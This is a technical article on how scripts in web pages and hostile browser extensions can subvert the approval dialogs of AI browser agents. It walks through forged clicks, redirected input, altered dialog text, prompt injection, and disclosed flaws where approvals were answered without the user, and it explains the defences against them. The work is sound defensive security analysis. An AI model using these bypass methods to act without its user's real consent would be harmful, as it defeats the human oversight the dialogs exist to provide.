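# Protecting AI agents' approval dialogs from scripts in web pages

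## Approval dialogs in browser agents and what a web-page script can reach

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Examples include auto browse, which Google builds into Chrome; Claude in Chrome, an extension from Anthropic; and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can work in its own browser on a remote computer. These agents often operate inside accounts the user has already signed in to, so a mistake can send a message or delete a file in the user's name. The common safeguard is an approval dialog, a prompt where the user allows or refuses an action the agent proposes.

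The dialog exists largely because the agent can go wrong. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to all browser agents. In this attack, a web page, an advertisement or a product review contains instructions, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A dialog lets the user approve or reject the agent's proposed action before it takes effect. But the user's answer also passes through software. Without having to fool the AI model, a script running in a web page may be able to answer for the user, use a click that the user meant for something else, or change what the user sees before answering.

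### One email, from request to sending

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to email a signed lease, lease.pdf, to the landlord at landlord@homes.example. The agent opens the user's webmail at mail.example, starts a new message, fills in the address, subject and text, and attaches the file. The software around the model should stop the agent before it presses Send.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists sending communications among the actions for which Gemini, the model behind auto browse, aims to ask for confirmation. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes a similar default for Claude's direct connection to Gmail. In Chrome, a mixture of fixed rules and model judgements triggers the pause, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before it sends a message. Presumably, the dialog will sometimes fail to appear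 when it should.

When the agent pauses for approval as intended, its software draws a dialog with the text "Send this email to landlord@homes.example with lease.pdf attached?" and buttons marked Allow and Deny. The user reads it and clicks Allow. The operating system passes the click to the browser. The browser finds the element under the pointer and sends an event to the code behind it, which passes a "yes" to the agent's software. The agent then presses Send.

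The agent's software receives only a notice that a button was clicked, and from that it has to infer that the user read the dialog, understood it and agreed.

An agent's action can differ from what the user approved even when no attacker is present. The reporter in TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* opened the details of a proposed email, found them satisfactory and clicked Allow. The email arrived seconds later, but ChatGPT had failed to send the attachment. In the lease example, the purpose of the message is to deliver the attachment.

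### Starting a task and approving its action

The user in the example consents at least twice, first to the task and then to the sending. With Google's Gemini, the user reviews a plan and clicks a button to start, and Gemini is meant to ask again before it sends anything. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a further permission, for access to each new website, and states that users still need to review important actions on sites they have allowed.

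A flaw may therefore let an attacker bypass one of the user's consents but not the other. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, as of July 14, a hostile extension could use a forged click to start one of a few preset Claude in Chrome tasks, but the default mode still required the user to approve the actions that followed. If the user had turned approvals off, the task could proceed without further consent.

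The protection the second consent gives depends on the settings, which change over time. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users now choose between three modes. Under "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts, though in the older of the two side panels one approved plan can cover many steps. Under "Automatically approve", the default in the newer side panel, Claude reviews each action for safety and pauses only when needed. Under "Skip all approvals", it neither pauses nor checks. Anthropic's list of actions that always need explicit permission does not include sending an email, so Claude might send the lease in the default mode without showing a dialog. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to switch to manual approval, when Claude sends messages in their name.

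*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents from Level 0 to Level 3 by how much authority people give them, regardless of how capable the model is. An agent that needs approval at critical points is at Level 2. The same model would be at Level 3 if the approvals were removed.

### Where the dialog appears and who controls it

A dialog that asks about the lease could appear in any of five places, and they differ in who can change it.

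| Place | Who controls what appears there | What a script in the web page can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| The web page | The site, and in practice every script running in the page | Read it, reword it, cover it or try to click it |
| An extension's panel | The extension's developer | Nothing directly; it can send messages if the extension accepts them |
| Browser-owned interface (prompts and panels that the browser draws outside any web page) | The browser's maker | Nothing directly |
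| The operating system | The system's maker, with some wording from the program that asks | Nothing directly |
| A second device, such as a phone | The makers of the device and of the app on it | Nothing, unless the attacker also has a foothold there |

The web page is the most exposed of these places, but asking the user there can make sense because the webmail site has an exact record of which file it attached to the draft, while the agent may have only its reading of the page. WebMCP, a draft browser interface through which sites offer ready-made functions to agents, allows for such questions. Google (2026) suggests that a site request a confirmation dialog for a sensitive action such as a purchase. In a Cloudflare hotel-booking demonstration, the booking waits until the user presses a confirmation button in the browser.

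The agent then has to rely on the site's claim that a person pressed the button. The documentation for agent-browser, a tool that lets AI agents drive a browser, tells developers not to accept a page's claim that the user has consented, and to apply the agent's own confirmation rules to consequential actions. The standard's designers have not settled the matter either. Security guidance from June (Google, 2026) describes consent across several parties as still under discussion.

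Claude in Chrome puts its Allow and Deny buttons in the extension's side panel, though the same request can also appear in Anthropic's Cowork and Claude Code products. An extension can instead draw its dialog inside the web page, in which case the first row of the table applies, regardless of the logo on the dialog.

Chrome's auto browse relies on interface elements that belong to the browser. The agent's tab has a badge and a glow, a side panel lists the agent's steps, and a notice appears at the top of the browser when a step needs the user's attention. The last click may still happen in the page, since 9to5Google (2026) reports that users must press the buy button, or the post button on a social network, themselves. If Chrome handled the lease this way, the user would look at the real draft and click the webmail site's own Send button. This is better than a summary in a dialog in that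 the user sees the message itself, but any script in the webmail page could alter what the user sees.

Outside the browser, a desktop program can show the approval dialog in its own window, or the operating system can display it, and scripts in web pages do not run in either place.

The second device is already partly available. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer with none of the user's extensions, and its confirmation requests appear in the chat, in a task the user can start from the web or a mobile app. A script in the webmail page would then run on one machine while the dialog appeared on another. The separation is weaker if the user opens the chat in an ordinary browser, because the chat is then also a web page, and an extension with access to it could run a script there.

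### How a script comes to run in a page

Most scripts in a page are there because the site's owner intended them to be. A webmail page, for example, is a large program that the site's owner wrote, and the browser runs it each time the user opens the inbox. A dishonest owner can write hostile code, and an agent that searches the web for a user will open pages whose owners neither the agent nor the user knows. An injected script is code that the page's owner did not intend to include, and it can get into a page in three ways.

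Cross-site scripting is one way for an attacker to run code in a site's page. The site accepts input from the attacker, such as a comment or part of a link, and puts it into a page without making sure the browser will treat it as text. The browser then runs it as code. According to MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, the attacker's code can do whatever the site's own code can do, including changing everything on the page and making requests with the user's credentials.

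A compromised supplier leads to much the same result. Sites load other companies' code for advertising, statistics or bot checks, and that code runs as part of the page. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes how a scripting flaw in one supplier's component let instructions reach an earlier version of Claude's Chrome extension without any permission prompt.

The third route is an extension's content script, the part of a browser extension that runs inside web pages. Google's *Content scripts* explains that such a script runs in an "isolated world", where its variables are separate from those of the page and of other extensions. But the script, the page and the other extensions all share the page's content. In Google's example, a page and an extension each attach a greeting to the same button, so one click produces both greetings. An Allow button in a page is shared in the same way, so the isolation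 does not protect it.

Broad access of this kind is common among legitimate extensions. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the installation prompt for OpenAI's own extension may include permission to read and change all data on all websites. An agent that works across the web needs similar access, as does an attacker who wants to run a content script in the right page.

### What the same-origin policy stops

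Browsers separate sites by origin. Braun's *Origins, Sites and other Terminologies* explains that an origin usually consists of a scheme, a host and a port. These are roughly the "https" and the "mail.example" at the start of an address, plus a number that is normally hidden. IETF's *The Web Origin Concept* (2011), the internet standard on the subject, treats the origin as the scope of authority within which a browser lets content act. Under the same-origin policy, a script in a page from news.example cannot read the inbox at mail.example or rewrite a dialog there, even when both pages are open.

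The same-origin policy treats a script as part of the page it runs in, regardless of where the script came from. Code that mail.example loads from a supplier runs with the authority of mail.example, as does code injected through a cross-site scripting flaw. A content script runs on every site that its extension's permissions cover.

A page can also still send information to other sites. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* notes that banning this would abolish the hyperlink, so the web has to tolerate two kinds of attack. In cross-site request forgery, a page at one site makes the browser send a request to another, which may act on the request because the user is signed in there. In clickjacking, the attacker tricks the user into clicking an element they did not mean to click. Google's *Same-origin policy* describes the usual form, in which a page embeds another site and lays transparent buttons over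 it.

A browser agent opens a new gap in the separation between sites because it carries information from one to another. Parker warns that a compromised agent with unrestricted access could in effect undo that separation. Because the agent can act across sites, a script with less authority than the agent has a reason to attack the approval dialog. An example is a script in a page at news.example that can influence the agent but cannot open the user's mail. A script already running in mail.example can send email without the agent, so the dialog doesn't stop it.

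### Three ways an approval can fail to be the user's

**Forged input** is a click or key press created by a script rather than the user. In the lease example, the dialog appears, a script sends a click event to the Allow button, and the agent's software records a "yes" while the user is away. Browsers mark each event with a flag, isTrusted, that distinguishes the browser's own events from those a page script creates, but the flag helps only if the code behind the button checks it.

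**Redirected input** comes from the user's own key press or click, but it lands on something the user did not mean to answer. The blog text/plain describes a page that asks the visitor to hold down the Enter key, then opens a second site in a new window, where the same key press confirms a transaction. This attack is called keyjacking when it uses a key press. Browsers reserve some powerful features for pages with user activation, a record that the user has recently interacted with the page, but a redirected click creates that record just as an intended one does.

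In an **altered display** attack, the user clicks Allow intentionally, but the dialog's wording or surroundings misstate what will happen. A script might change the address in the draft while the dialog still shows the landlord's, or swap lease.pdf for a different file between the user's click and the agent's.

Moving the dialog out of the page largely defeats forged input, since the script can no longer send an event to the button. It is less effective against the other two attacks. Redirected input needs no such access, and text/plain notes that browsers' own prompts were once open to it. Altered display can also survive the move, because an agent that composes its question from what it read in the webmail page may repeat a falsehood that a script put there.

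Defenders differ on what to prioritize. Some would check the input and reject any click or key press that a script created. Others would move the dialog to a place that no page script can reach. A third approach guards against accidental keys and clicks, for example by having the buttons ignore input for a moment after the dialog appears. A fourth would tie each approval to the exact action, so that it covers only a specific address and file. A fifth would rely less on dialogs and set tighter limits on what agents can do, whether or not somebody clicks Allow.

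## Whether a hostile browser extension is a fair test of an approval step

For most of the flaws they reported in AI agents' approvals during 2026, researchers assumed that the user had already installed a hostile extension, or a legitimate one that an attacker had since taken over. Getting past the approval dialog shows very little if such an extension could do the same damage without the agent, because a better dialog would not protect the user. But the dialog may be the only protection against misuse if the agent gives the extension powers it did not have.

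### Five disclosures and the vendors' answers

- January: Google fixed a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel, catalogued as CVE-2026-0628, after Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the panel did not adequately keep out code from extensions.
- March: Koi disclosed that Claude's Chrome extension had checked too loosely which web address an instruction came from, a flaw that any website could exploit and that Anthropic and its supplier had fixed by February 24.
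- May: LayerX, a browser security company, reported under the name ClaudeBleed that the same extension did not verify who was sending it commands, and Anthropic, which said it already knew of the problem, issued an update that LayerX considers partial.
- July: The Hacker News reported a finding by Manifold Security that the extension did not check whether a person had made the click that starts a task, which Anthropic had closed as part of ClaudeBleed and had not patched by July 14.
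- November: Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, reported for the company Forever Security that Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Anthropic's desktop program, did not check that instructions and approvals came from the user, and Anthropic, which accepted the report as valid, plans to retire the feature but had left it exploitable in early November.

As of December 2026, the January and March entries are fixed. The most recent public accounts of the other three date from July and November, so Anthropic may have fixed them since without announcing it. The status of ClaudeBleed is particularly unclear. Anthropic told Manifold that the report remained open "pending a complete fix", but before June 9 it marked the internal report meant to cover that fix as resolved. The Hacker News examined the July 7 version and found that the weakness Manifold had described was still there.

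In July, Manifold's forged click started a task, but by default Claude still had to ask for approval before reading any mail. In Forever's November test, the approval dialogs appeared in a web page that the extension controlled, and a script answered them. Claude then installed a software package on the computer with nobody at the keyboard. The package only opened the Calculator app, but the researchers say the same access could have been used to steal files.

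Manifold rated its finding 7.7 out of 10 on CVSS, a common scale for the severity of flaws, and 9.6 where the user had turned approvals off. The scores are Manifold's own, and Anthropic had published no advisory by July 14. The 1.9-point difference roughly indicates how much protection Manifold thought the dialog offered. The dialog might protect users less today, under the newer default that pauses only when needed.

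The November finding has limits too. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the researchers reported no real-world attacks. The attack worked only if the user was signed in to both Claude's website and the desktop program, with Dispatch turned on and the computer awake. The test used one computer. Forever describes the same attack reaching a second computer through a shared account and claims that two other Claude features are vulnerable to it, but has demonstrated neither.

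### The case that this is outside the agent maker's duty

When a user installs an extension in Chrome, the browser warns which sites the extension will be able to read and change. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats accepting that warning as consent to the access. According to Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ*, an extension that reads emails or passwords on a site it has permission for is working as intended, while access without the matching permission is a security bug. The policy has to allow this because useful extensions, such as password managers, can't work without sensitive data. In a discussion on Chromium's extensions mailing list about an extension that copies data out of a page (Elderson and Dunk, 2026), Dunk answered that a user who accepts the install warning allows the extension full access to the data on that site.

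Browsers also give a site few ways to resist an extension. Chromium gives an extension more privileges than the pages it may run on and lets it remove protections the site's owner has set. Chromium does not intend its isolation of content scripts to protect the page either. An agent maker therefore cannot promise to keep a permitted extension away from an approval dialog shown in a web page, and a bank has the same problem with the confirmation button on its payment page.

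An extension with permission for mail.example can send email without the agent, as can any other script in that page. If a researcher has such an extension answer the agent's approval dialog, the result is an email that the extension could have sent anyway. Hardening the dialog would make the user no safer, because the attacker would send the email without using the agent.

Software makers apply the same reasoning to whole computers. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes attacks by anyone who can already run software under the user's account, because no application can defend itself against that person. Anthropic reasoned similarly in March after the security company Armadin found a way out of the protected environment around Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports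 that Anthropic declined the finding because an attacker would already have to be running code on the machine.

Vendors have also pointed to consent that the user gave earlier. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports of weaknesses in the browsers built into several coding assistants. Both companies cited Workspace Trust, a prompt in which a developer agrees to trust a project folder. The equivalent argument about extensions is that a user who accepts the install warning has consented to whatever the extension does afterward.

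In the published accounts of the five disclosures, neither Anthropic nor Google relies on this argument. Google fixed its flaw. Anthropic closed the Dispatch report as a duplicate of something it had already found, and treated Manifold's forged click as part of a problem it was tracking. The companies seem to have accepted that the flaws in these cases were theirs, and the disagreement is about whether the fixes were complete and how long they took.

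### The case that the agent changes what an extension can do

An extension's permission covers particular sites, whereas a browser agent may work on any site the user has signed in to. LayerX's demonstration extension had no permissions at all. Shrivastava reports in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* that the researchers used Claude to share files from Google Drive, send email through Gmail and extract code from a private GitHub repository. The user had granted the authority for these actions to Claude, not to the extension. LayerX calls this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of the wrong caller.

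Chromium's position supports this side as much as the other. If users decide what access to allow by granting permissions, they never agreed to access beyond those permissions. The browser may have behaved correctly throughout, since it detected only Claude opening Gmail, which Claude had permission to do. Chromium therefore has nothing to fix, and only the agent's maker can check whom the agent is working for.

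The gap is wider when an agent can act outside the browser. Chrome's debugger permission lets an extension automate any website, so it carries a broad warning. Chromium holds that even this permission should not let an extension download and run a program. Chrome does allow a few set ways of opening a desktop program, but an extension can exchange messages with one only if the program's maker has listed that extension. Dispatch gave an extension with access to a single website a way to run commands on the computer, which is far more than anyone would expect from the install warning for that website. Weizman's general objection is that being signed in to a website is not evidence that someone authorised a command on their machine.

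If an update to an extension requests permissions beyond those already granted, Chrome also disables the extension and asks the user whether to accept them. Gaining the same access through an agent doesn't trigger this step. For example, a user might install a tool that saves chats with an agent as documents. The tool plausibly needs to read the agent's website, and the install warning names that site. But the warning doesn't mention that whoever controls the tool might also be able to have the agent send email.

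A user can end up with a hostile extension without being careless, because it may not have been hostile when they installed it. Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009) distinguished malicious extensions from "benign-but-buggy" ones, which an attacker can exploit. An update can also be compromised. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that in October a maliciously modified copy of Anthropic's coding extension was available on Cursor's marketplace for about eleven hours. That marketplace serves a code editor rather than a browser, so the case is only an analogy, but the users had good reason to think they were installing a known product.

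Google's response to the Gemini panel flaw also supports this side, because Google fixed it as a vulnerability even though an attacker needed a malicious extension to exploit it. Palo Alto Networks, quoted by SecurityWeek, explains that the panel was worth attacking because AI browsers give the assistant "direct, privileged access to the browsing environment". An extension that gets into such a panel may gain access beyond its own permissions.

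Weizman told Help Net Security that developers can't use a coding agent in a project they haven't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the trust prompt therefore protects nobody. He offers no figures, and "everyone" is surely too strong. But the install warning for an extension has a similar weakness, since users often have to accept broad access or do without the tool. Anthropic's position on folder trust may also be unsettled, since it declined a report that Forever filed on July 23 and accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day.

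The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Forever sells endpoint security, and Palo Alto Networks promotes its own browser in the article that presents its findings. This is a reason to discount the more dramatic wording, such as Forever's talk of infiltrating organisations, but less of a reason to doubt the flaws themselves, because Anthropic accepted the Dispatch report and The Hacker News confirmed Manifold's findings in the published extension.

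### Comparing the extension's powers before and after

Both sides are arguing about what the agent lets the extension do that it couldn't already do. This can be checked case by case by listing what the extension can do with the permissions the user gave it, then what it can do through the agent with the approval step in place. The agent's maker is responsible for anything that appears only in the second list. Chromium uses similar reasoning when it declines reports about extensions running code among a page's own scripts, saying that this "does not represent any increased capability or access".

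The answer for the lease email depends on which extension the user has installed.

| What the user has allowed | What the extension can do alone | What it gains if the agent's approval fails | Fair test of the approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to mail.example | Read the mailbox and send the lease | Nothing, as far as this email is concerned | No |
| Access to the agent's website only | Read and change the user's chats with the agent | It can send the lease from the user's mailbox | Yes |
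| No access to any site | Nothing in the mailbox | It can send the lease, if the agent accepts its commands | Yes |
| Access to every site | Read and send mail from any account open in that browser | Nothing for this email, but it may run programs if the agent controls the computer | Only for actions outside that browser |

The comparison has to use the permissions the user granted the extension. Otherwise, a vendor could dismiss any report by assuming an extension with access to everything, and a researcher could overstate a flaw by demonstrating an attack with an extension that already had the access the attack appears to gain.

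It also has to count completed actions separately from proposed ones. In July, with approvals on, Manifold's script could show the user an approval dialog they hadn't requested. That helps an attacker, because a hurried user might click Allow, but the attacker still needed the click. In November, the extension could complete the action without the user's click. The same forged start to a task can therefore be a modest flaw in one product and a severe one in another.

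Many extensions have access to every site, so they can already use accounts that are open in the same browser without the agent's help. This is true of the lease email, so an agent should not be judged by whether such an extension can send mail. The agent can give an extension new access when an account is open only somewhere else. For example, if the user has signed in to mail.example only in a cloud browser that the agent operates, an extension on the user's own computer cannot open that mailbox itself, whatever its permissions. It could still reach the mailbox through the agent if it controlled the page where the user chats with the agent.

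An agent can search a large mailbox and pick out what is valuable, but I would not count this as a gain for an extension that already has access to the mailbox. The extension can send the text to the attacker, who can run an AI model on it.

By this comparison, all five disclosures describe a real gain for the attacker, although in July the default approval blocked most of it. Anthropic's refusal of the Armadin report looks more reasonable, because an attacker who can run code on the user's machine can already do a great deal of harm there. The Decoder reported that Anthropic would not fix another flaw, also found by LayerX, in which text from a calendar entry could lead Claude to run a program on the user's computer without a confirmation dialog. That refusal is harder to defend, because someone who can only add a calendar entry starts with almost no power over the computer.

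### Permissions, allowlists and the Chrome Web Store

Users can reduce the risk by giving fewer extensions access. After the July report, Arntz (2026), in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, advised them to remove extensions they do not recognise or use, and to limit the assistant's access to sensitive accounts. He also suggested disabling Claude's extension on systems that hold sensitive mail or documents until Anthropic shipped a fuller fix. Keeping the number of extensions down is hard, partly because companies promote their own. Arntz's article, published on the Malwarebytes site, ends by inviting readers to install that company's browser add-on.

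Access to the agent's own website is the first permission to check, because both the July and November attacks depended on it and few extensions need it. A user could also keep the agent in a separate browser profile with no other extensions. After an extension is removed, scripts it has already placed in an open page keep running until the user leaves or reloads the page. Removing it also doesn't recover anything it has already sent to an attacker.

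Reviewing permissions would not have caught LayerX's demonstration extension, which required none. Fixing that kind of flaw requires changing the agent. LayerX recommended, among other things, that Claude's extension accept messages only from extensions on a trusted list. Such a list depends on extensions having genuine identifiers, and Chromium warns that an extension from outside the Chrome Web Store can easily imitate another's.

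Organisations can go further and let employees install only extensions on an approved list. Chrome's enterprise settings also let administrators keep extensions off chosen sites, such as the agent's. This would protect the approval dialogs there even if an approved extension later received a bad update. A determined employee may still get around the policy, because by default Chromium treats enterprise policies as a security boundary against the local user only on ChromeOS.

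The larger gap is that an allowlist covers only the computers the organisation manages. Forever argues that if an employee uses the same personal Claude account at home and on a work laptop, with Dispatch on, an extension in the home browser could send commands to the laptop. The company says it has seen personal accounts set up this way on its customers' work computers. An organisation would therefore need to control which accounts its desktop agents accept, as well as which extensions its browsers run. According to The Hacker News, the researchers also advise turning off the cross-device feature where nobody needs it.

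Google's store rules apply to the extension's developer. In *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, Walton (2026) announced a ban, enforced from August 1, 2026, on extensions "designed to circumvent safety guardrails, usage restrictions, or other protective measures" that AI services have put in place. On a plain reading, the ban covers an extension built to answer an AI service's approval dialog for the user, because the dialog is a protective measure.

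Google may have aimed the rule at extensions that help users evade an AI service's restrictions. CyberInsider interprets it that way, though it notes that Google gave no specific examples. Android Authority's headline, *Google is finally banning Chrome extensions that let you jailbreak chatbots*, reflects the same reading. Users of those extensions want the safeguard gone, whereas in the attacks described here the safeguard protects the user from the extension. The rule's wording is broad enough to cover both, but Google has not confirmed that it will apply the rule to these attacks.

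The word "designed" also limits the rule, which covers an extension that someone wrote or altered for the purpose, but probably not a legitimate extension with a flaw that an attacker exploits. An older provision in Google's *Program Policies* is more useful there, since it allows Google to remove a product whose vulnerability could compromise another application. Google enforces both provisions through the store. Its reviews may catch some offending extensions early, but losing a store listing will not deter an attacker who already intends to break the law.

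The provision most relevant to the lease email predates the AI rule. Google's policies in force in January 2026 already prohibited extensions from sending messages for a user without letting the user confirm the content and recipients. An extension that secretly approved the email would break that rule whether or not an AI service was involved. The rule also applies to an agent that is itself a Chrome extension. It is unclear whether such an agent meets the requirement when the user has chosen a mode that lets it act without asking.

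## Checking that the click or key press came from a person

Store rules and install warnings are meant to keep hostile extensions off the user's computer. If one gets there anyway, or a site flaw lets an attacker's script into a page, the agent's software can still refuse an answer that no person gave. Under this approach, the handler (the code behind an Allow button) should act only on clicks and key presses that came from a person. Developers can easily leave this check out, and its absence was the flaw described in the July forged-click report.

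A handler can use two signals from the browser. The isTrusted flag describes a single event, such as a click, while user activation describes recent activity across the whole page.

### How a browser marks its own events

When a button is clicked, its handler receives an event, which is a record of what happened and where. A script can forge a click by creating an event with the same details the browser would fill in, so without the flag, the handler would have trouble telling a forged click from a real one.

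In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, Buchanan (2015) proposed the isTrusted flag for Chrome. Buchanan defines it as true if a user action generated the event, and false if a script created or modified the event or sent it with dispatchEvent, the standard function for delivering an event to an element. The proposal was mainly for extensions such as Password Alert, which warns people who type their Google password into another site. Password Alert needed a way to distinguish the user's events from those of scripts in the page. According to MDN's *Event.isTrusted*, the flag has worked across browsers since July 2015.

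The rules for isTrusted are in the DOM Standard, which describes how programs read and change a page. The source code of Servo, an open-source browser engine, includes the standard's steps as comments. In the copy on Docs.rs, one of the steps for initialising an event sets isTrusted to false. The browser sets it to true only for events that it dispatches itself. A script cannot change isTrusted afterwards, because it is read-only. A script also cannot replay a saved click as a trusted event, because dispatchEvent sets isTrusted back to false.

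An event flagged as trusted did not necessarily come from a person. Van Kesteren (2016), an editor of the DOM Standard, concluded that basically any event the browser dispatches counts as trusted, including a message that one script has sent to another. The notable exception is click(), a method that lets a script press a button as if the user had clicked it. Browsers mark the resulting event as untrusted. Michalski (2014) had asked why this one method was treated differently when events caused by other script calls, such as moving the keyboard focus, counted as trusted. An approval dialog's handler should therefore check the click or key press itself, not an event that follows from it.

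A developer also has to remember the check in every handler that matters. Van Kesteren (2021) suggested an option that would let developers request only trusted events from the browser. In the same discussion, Browning called the option trustedOnly and was unsure whether it was worth specifying by itself. The option would make the check tidier, but a developer could forget to set it just as easily.

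### What user activation records

Browsers use user activation to stop pages from abusing features such as pop-up windows. WHATWG's *User interaction*, a chapter of the HTML Standard, defines it with a single stored time for each window, the time *t* of the last qualifying interaction. The browser's maker chooses a fixed duration *d*.

- The window has sticky activation if now ≥ *t*.
- The window has transient activation if *t* ≤ now < *t* + *d*.

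Before the user has done anything, *t* is plus infinity and neither condition holds. A click sets *t* to the current time, so both hold. Transient activation expires after *d*, while sticky activation lasts as long as the page does.

Under the standard, *d* should be a few seconds at most, so that the user can connect their action with what the page does next. Chrome allows five seconds, according to text/plain. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, increased its limit to five seconds to match other browsers (Rousso, 2022, *increase transient activation duration to 5s*).

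Some features consume the activation when a page uses them. The browser then sets *t* to minus infinity, so the sticky condition stays true but the transient one is false until the user acts again. The browser does this in every frame of the page (a frame is a page embedded inside another) because a malicious site could otherwise use many nested frames to get several uses out of a single click.

The standard sorts the features that depend on activation into four levels.

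| Level | What the browser requires | What happens after use |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky | At least one interaction with the page | The page can use the feature again |
| Transient | An interaction within the last few seconds | The page can use it again until the time runs out |
| Transient, consuming | An interaction within the last few seconds | The next use needs a new interaction |
| History-action | An interaction since the last such use, with no time limit | The next use needs a new interaction |

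The last level applies to features that could make it hard for the user to go back to an earlier page. The features that text/plain lists as needing some form of activation include going full screen, asking for a file to upload, writing to the clipboard, and letting the password manager fill in a password where page scripts can read it. According to MDN's *Transient activation*, opening a window consumes the activation.

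Only certain events create user activation. Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, quotes the standard's list, which includes pressing a mouse button and pressing any key other than Escape or one of the browser's own shortcuts. MDN's *Sticky activation* explains that moving the mouse or turning its wheel does not create activation, because people do both without meaning to interact with the page. Every event on the list must also have isTrusted set to true, so a forged click does not create activation.

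An approval handler could use activation as a second condition, since current browsers have let page scripts read both forms of activation since November 2023, according to MDN's *UserActivation*. But a click anywhere in the page counts, and WebKit's *The User Activation API* explains that a click in an embedded frame from another site also activates the page around it. For example, clicking an advertisement in such a frame on a webmail page activates the webmail page too. Transient activation therefore shows only that somebody interacted with the page or a frame inside it in the last five seconds, which may have nothing to do with the Allow button.

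Sticky activation is weaker evidence, and browser makers are planning to let it last longer. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2025) describes a Chrome change that preserves it when the user moves to another page of the same origin, partly so that a phone can show its keyboard when the new page puts the cursor in a text box. *Preserve sticky user activation across same-origin navigations, block carry-over through cross-origin redirects* (klee, 2026) proposes the same for WebKit, except when the browser is redirected through another origin. This is reasonable for showing keyboards, but it makes sticky activation less useful for checking approvals, because a page could have it before the user has touched anything on that page.

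### From the Allow button to the sent email

Suppose the dialog about the lease appears in a web page, and the agent's software runs separately in the background. When the user presses the mouse button over Allow, the browser updates the activation time before it delivers the events to the handler. A developer can add a check at each step from then until the email is sent.

| Step | Check | What it rejects | What can still get through |
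|---|---|---|---|
| The browser delivers a click to the Allow button | isTrusted is true | A click that a script created | A real click that the user meant for something else |
| The handler prepares its answer | The page has transient activation | An answer in a page that nobody has touched for several seconds | An answer just after the user clicked elsewhere in the page |
| The agent's software receives a "yes" | The message came from the dialog's own page | Commands from other sites and other extensions | A command from a script inside the dialog's page |
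| The software looks for the matching request | The request is open and nobody has answered it | Repeated answers, and answers to questions the agent never asked | A "yes" to a question that misdescribed the action |
| The agent is about to press Send | The draft still matches what the agent last saw | A changed address or attachment | A change that the check cannot detect |

The activation check adds little once the handler has confirmed that the click is genuine, because a genuine click has normally activated the page already. It is more useful where there is no click event to inspect, such as in code that runs a moment after the click.

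### Checking who sent the command

The isTrusted check protects only the button. The button's handler ends by sending a message, and if a script can send the same message another way, it bypasses both the button and the check.

In a browser extension, the background software is usually a worker, a program with no page of its own, so it receives a message about the click instead of the click itself. The event that delivers the message is trusted even when a script sent it, so checking isTrusted there does not show that a person clicked. The worker cannot check user activation either, because browsers do not give workers access to it. If the message includes a claim that the user clicked, that claim is only as reliable as the sender.

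The worker can, however, check where the message came from. Chrome itself adds details of the sender to each extension message, such as the sending extension's identifier and the address of the page, so the sender cannot simply claim to be someone else. The worker should compare these details with a short list of senders allowed to answer an approval, ideally just the page that shows the dialog.

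The comparison has to be exact. A loose check caused the flaw that Koi reported in March, and a missing check caused the one LayerX reported in May. Confirming that a message came from the agent's own extension is also not enough, because the extension's content scripts run inside web pages and send messages under the same identifier. A content script may need to report what a page contains, but it has no need to approve an email, so the receiving software should refuse such an approval from it.

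A remote service has the same problem. If the user answers in a chat page, the browser sends the "yes" to the company's server as an ordinary web request, without the isTrusted flag. The server can check that the request belongs to a signed-in user and came from the company's own site, but it can't independently tell whether anyone pressed a button.

Sender verification fails if the attacker's script is already in the page that shows the dialog, because the script can send the approval message from the right address without using the Allow button. Developers can fix this only by moving the dialog out of the page or by requiring proof that a page script cannot produce, such as a signed approval from another device.

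### Genuine input without a hand on the mouse

Browser makers let software produce input that counts as real because developers test websites with programs that control the browser. These tests are of little use if the browser treats a program's clicks differently from a person's. A shared browser test on Searchfox confirms that a page has neither form of activation before an automated click and both after it. The HTML Standard also defines an optional command that lets a testing tool use up a page's activation.

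A program that controls the browser through one of these interfaces can therefore pass both checks, and so can an extension with Chrome's debugger permission. As with other extensions, this matters mainly when the agent can access something that the program or extension cannot.

Assistive technology also produces genuine input. Under the HTML Standard, browsers should let people activate a button by keyboard or voice, and should fire a click event when they do. Someone who approves the lease by voice gives a valid answer without moving a mouse. A developer who required natural mouse movement as further evidence of a person would block this user, and a program that controls the browser could imitate the movement.

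Both signals show only that the input arrived through the browser, not that the person who pressed the button read the dialog or meant to answer it.

### When the agent itself clicks

The checks so far treat input from the browser as the user's and input from scripts as fake. A browser agent complicates this because it is meant to click. Chrome's documentation, quoted in PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last*, describes agents that simulate mouse clicks and typing "as though it were the human user". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Atomicity for Agents* that to the browser the agent is "just another source of input events".

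Some agents instead run scripts in the page, and the clicks those scripts create would have isTrusted set to false. A site that checks the flag would ignore them, which gives the agent's maker a reason to send input through the browser. That input has isTrusted set to true and activates the page, just as the user's would.

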